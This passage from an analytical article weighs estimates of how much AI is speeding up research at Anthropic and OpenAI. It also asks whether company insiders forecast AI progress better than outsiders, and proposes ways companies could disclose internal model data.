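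A sevenfold uplift would have odd implications. By Tadepalli's calculation, it would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than do without its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to only a 1.3-fold uplift, which would make overall progress about 10% to 12% faster.

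The OpenAI survey probably understates AI's total effect, because GPT-5.2 was itself a useful research assistant. That matters less here because GPT-5.2 dates from the end of 2025, soon after METR's baseline period. The larger problem is that OpenAI's staff may be getting less from AI than Anthropic's. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift was slightly higher than 1.3.

Tadepalli also objects that faster AI research may not quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts in every other field, where data may be hard to collect. METR's evidence is not relevant to that step. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts more of the revision but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

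It is therefore still unclear whether the August forecast was too slow. The forecast failed badly within three months if AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, but there was little wrong with it if the factor is closer to 1.2. Most of the evidence that could show which figure is right is in the part of METR's report that Anthropic removed.

### Do insiders forecast better?

Company staff at least start from current figures. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's report surprised anyone, because people at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 in its safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before the report. Greenblatt, an outsider who follows the subject closely, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Outsiders had some of the relevant information but gave it too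 little weight, as Metaculus forecasters did with OpenAI's warning about biological risk.

Access to better data does not guarantee better forecasts. Dario Amodei could see how much of Anthropic's code AI was writing, but his forecast of when it would reach 90% was still too early. AISI's staff had tested the strongest models and were still surprised by how soon AI broke into their hardest network. On the LEAP panel, people who worked in the AI industry gave much the same forecasts as everyone else. However, few of them would have seen the most secret results, and those who had might not have felt free to use them.

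Motives are harder to allow for than access, because they can bias reports in either direction. A company that is selling shares or seeking customers gains from seeming to advance quickly. But Anthropic also has reasons to report slower progress, since its safety rules treat a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI as a threshold. Shortly before METR's report, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already had. Evidence of rapid progress also supports Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, which ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) notes.

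Anthropic's prediction of Nobel-level AI by early 2027 will soon be easier to judge. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this unlikely, credits the company for making a prediction, and asks it to add intermediate ones that outsiders could check. Without such predictions, nobody can tell whether an insider who turns out to be right had better judgment or just newer data. A fairer comparison would give outsiders the internal figures before asking both groups the same question.

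### Disclosures that narrow the gap

Outsiders can now see some of those figures. Between March and June 2026, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Anthropic has since shared a graph of the proportion of its research that AI can do, which the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast. OpenAI has published its researchers' answers about how much staff and compute they would trade for better AI.

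Anthropic released more data on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which co-founder Jared Kaplan gave the company's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Forecasters can extrapolate from these figures too, but Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A forecast about hacking or biology would still need a test of skill in that area.

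More simply, companies could disclose the date each model became available to most of their employees. METR used such dates to place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. If companies published them with a few standard test scores, even after a six-month delay, organisers could settle each forecast twice, once for the best public model and once for the best model in internal use. The delay would protect most commercial secrets, and forecasters would learn how out of date their starting points had been.
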